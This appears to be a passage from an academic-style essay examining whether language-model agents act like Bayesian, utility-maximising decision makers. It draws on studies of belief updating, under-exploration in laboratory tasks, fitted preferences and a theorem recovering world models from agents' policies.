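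*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent can act consistently on its stated probabilities even if they break the rules of probability. An agent can also choose well for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained language models to imitate the choices of a Bayesian assistant, then found beliefs in their internal activity that were consistent with Bayes' rule. But how clearly those beliefs could be read didn't predict how well a model's choices matched the assistant's, so it's unclear whether the beliefs caused the choices.

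### Exploring too little

Models do worse when they have to gather their own evidence. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments in up to ten rounds, seeing the results of each round before choosing the next. The tasks included finding the best protein variant and the best recipe for a chemical reaction. The models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, but no configuration beat it on average.

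To see why, the researchers used a second language model to extract beliefs from the written reasoning. A Bayesian agent can't predict whether its belief will move up or down. If its belief is at 0.6 and it expects to be at 0.7 after the next result, it should already be at 0.7. *Martingale Score* (2025) tested this by checking whether earlier beliefs predict later changes. As Akke and colleagues describe its results, models that reasoned without new data tended to drift back towards their initial opinions. In the laboratory tasks, all five models did the opposite and reacted too strongly to new results.

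Akke and colleagues first corrected the test for noise, which can make a rational agent appear to overreact. If an observer's reading of a belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, even if the belief hasn't changed. The overreaction remained after this correction.

The models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning passages, but they mostly chose experiments close to ones they had already seen. How strongly a model said it would explore was unrelated to how novel its choices were. The models explored much more when the researchers hid the list of past results but left them a statistical tool trained on those results. The researchers conclude that the models intend to explore but are too strongly influenced by whatever is in their context.

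Other experiments found the same weakness with simpler choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave models two options, each with a fixed chance of a reward, and found that they rarely rechecked the one they had abandoned. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made the choices look more varied without producing real exploration. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds delegating work to one of two partners. In most runs they settled on one partner within a few rounds and never switched, and in many runs they had picked the worse one.

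Behaviour of this kind can be dominated if the list of states is short. Suppose one partner succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks one by coin toss and keeps it for all 50 rounds, it expects 25 successes in either state. If it switches only when the first round fails, and then stays put, it has the better partner with probability 0.8 from the second round on and expects about 34 successes in either state. The actual agents were a little less rigid than the coin-tosser, but a capable system can evidently still act wastefully, judged by the task it has accepted.

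### Do models have a utility function?

If models don't simply act on their training loss, researchers may be able to infer what they do act on from their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation. The fitted utilities described larger models' choices better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested contained a cycle of preferences. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness, although a forced choice can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

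Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether one utility function is enough to describe a model's preferences. If a model has one utility function and independent noise, its choices must satisfy a stronger condition than having no cycles. Suppose it picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. It must then pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Seven open-weight models broke this rule by more than chance would allow in nearly every test, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

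Chawla and colleagues suggest that each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings. If a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Their fits needed between one and nearly five rankings. But some models also needed several rankings for city populations, so the rankings can't all be value systems. And for some models the best fit had only one ranking, although the test had rejected a single noisy ranking, so something besides a mixture of rankings must also affect their answers.

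Switching between rankings can be wasteful even if each ranking is sensible. If the parcel agent minimized only delay on half of its trips and only damage on the other half, it would average more delay and more damage than if it always took the middle road.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, while models retrained on a narrow task often did. But consistent answers about hypothetical outcomes don't show what a model will work to bring about. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore studies choices between real tasks, and cites recent work that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

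Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when the reward is an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer. Entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, no better than chance.

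Telling the models how important it was to perform well gave an entry a 76.8 per cent chance of beating one written without that instruction, so they weren't already doing their best. They also took some account of the reward, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor, or thought that even a low-ranked outcome was worth full effort. But the simplest explanation is that the fitted utility describes how a model answers one kind of question and isn't a loss function that guides its other work. In that case, we can't use it to decide which of the model's policies are dominated.

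### Competence instead of dominance

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a different theorem, about what agents know, without assuming that they are rational. The theorem covers an agent that follows instructions in a finite environment. The agent can always see its situation and can get from any situation to any other, and the chance that an action leads from one situation to the next never changes. Each instruction is a goal with up to n steps, possibly with alternatives, such as "repair the machine in this order, or find an engineer and report the fault".

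The theorem's premise is a bound on regret, meaning that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem then lets us work out each transition probability P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For example, if P is 1/2 and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on all goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.075.

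The proof asks the agent to make bets:

1. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. Give the agent the goal "press the button ten times, and have the door open either at most r times or more than r times", where its first move commits it to one of the two.
2. Raise r from 0 to 10. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. The best agent therefore bets on "more than r" until r reaches 3, then switches to "at most r".
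3. The switch at 3 shows that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 presses, the range would shrink to about 0.296 to 0.306.
4. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but the bound on regret limits how far off it can be.

Avoiding dominance wouldn't be enough to support this conclusion. The agent that always pulls the safe lever is undominated, but its policy contains no information about what the risky lever does. The agent that burns banknotes is undominated when every computable environment is possible, and it needn't know anything. Conversely, an agent that satisfies the regret bound can be dominated. If only one environment is possible, every suboptimal policy is dominated. An agent that reaches a goal 99 per cent as often as the best policy does is therefore dominated, but it may still contain an accurate model.

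The theorem also differs from Wald's in what it provides. It recovers how the true environment works, but it takes the goals as given and doesn't supply a prior over environments or a utility function. Richens and colleagues contrast this with Savage's approach, which could assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, without showing that it had learned anything. They claim only that the policy contains information about the environment, not that the agent uses it to plan.

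The result depends on the agent looking several steps ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its next action can be optimal without its policy revealing the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, not by how much.

The premise is demanding but testable. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so no useful bound held for every goal. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to agents that can't fully see their situation. The recovered model is less accurate for agents that randomise, because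 they can hide which of two options they think is better by mixing them. If every situation looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then nobody can recover them from it.

### An agent in a laboratory

Applying Wald's theorem to a deployed agent requires specifying its states, loss, policy and random device. An example is one of the agents that Akke and colleagues tested, first in their benchmark and then in a working laboratory. One benchmark dataset has 1,728 recipes, each combining a base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, the agent picks five recipes and looks up their yields. In the laboratory, it runs one round a day, orders supplies, operates the instruments and keeps notes.

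| | Benchmark | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every possible table of yields for the 1,728 recipes | Also mislabelled bottles, drifting instruments, late deliveries and how colleagues react |
| Loss | Shortfall of the best yield found | Some mixture of yield, cost, delay, safety and what the chemist really wanted |
| Policy | The model, its prompt and its settings | Also its tools, its notes and any update to the model during the run |
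| Random device | Random choice among likely next words | The same |

Everything in the benchmark column is fully specified. If yields are whole percentages, there are more than 10^3463 states and about 130 trillion possible first batches. Both numbers are finite, so the finite theorem applies, and any undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every table positive probability.

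But dominance rules out very little here. Testing the same recipe twice is dominated, because the agent could have tested a new recipe instead without lowering the best yield it finds. Every policy that never repeats a recipe is undominated. Consider a prior under which recipes' yields are independent and each is equally likely to be any percentage from 0 to 100. Whatever the agent has seen, all untested recipes are then equally promising, so all policies that never repeat have the same expected score, and no policy has a higher one. The timid searches that Akke and colleagues criticised are therefore undominated, as long as they don't repeat a recipe. They score badly because real yields follow patterns that a search using a better prior would exploit.

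In the laboratory, even the rule against repeating a test fails, because a second test can reveal a faulty instrument. Nobody can list all the possible states. Someone could add mislabelled bottles to the list, but not everything that might go wrong or every way people might respond to the agent.

The loss is nearly as difficult to specify. The chemist could set a price on a day's delay or a wasted reagent, but probably hasn't set one on every kind of damage or on an unclear report. The agent's training doesn't settle the loss either, because its developers rewarded it on many tasks, by many standards. If we infer the loss from what the agent does, we can make almost any policy look optimal.

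The policy is easier to specify. At any moment, the model, the software around it and the notes together determine the probability of each next action. An engineer can estimate these probabilities by restarting the agent many times from the same point, but only for the histories the engineer thinks to try. If the developer replaces the model on the fourth day, the agent finishes the job with a different policy from the one chosen at the start.

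The random device is the only ingredient the agent certainly has, since it draws each word at random and so can toss a coin and follow the result. To choose a whole plan at random, it must record the draw and still be able to find it days later. If its software shortens the notes and drops that line, the agent is like one that has forgotten its own moves.

Asking the agent to write down its probabilities doesn't supply the missing prior. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that records a probability and a summary of the evidence each time it uses a tool. The paper reports that this encourages coherent updates, but states that it isn't Bayesian inference, because the language model produces each new probability without stating how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. The agent also sees its whole history when it acts, so its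 actions needn't depend on the probability it wrote down.
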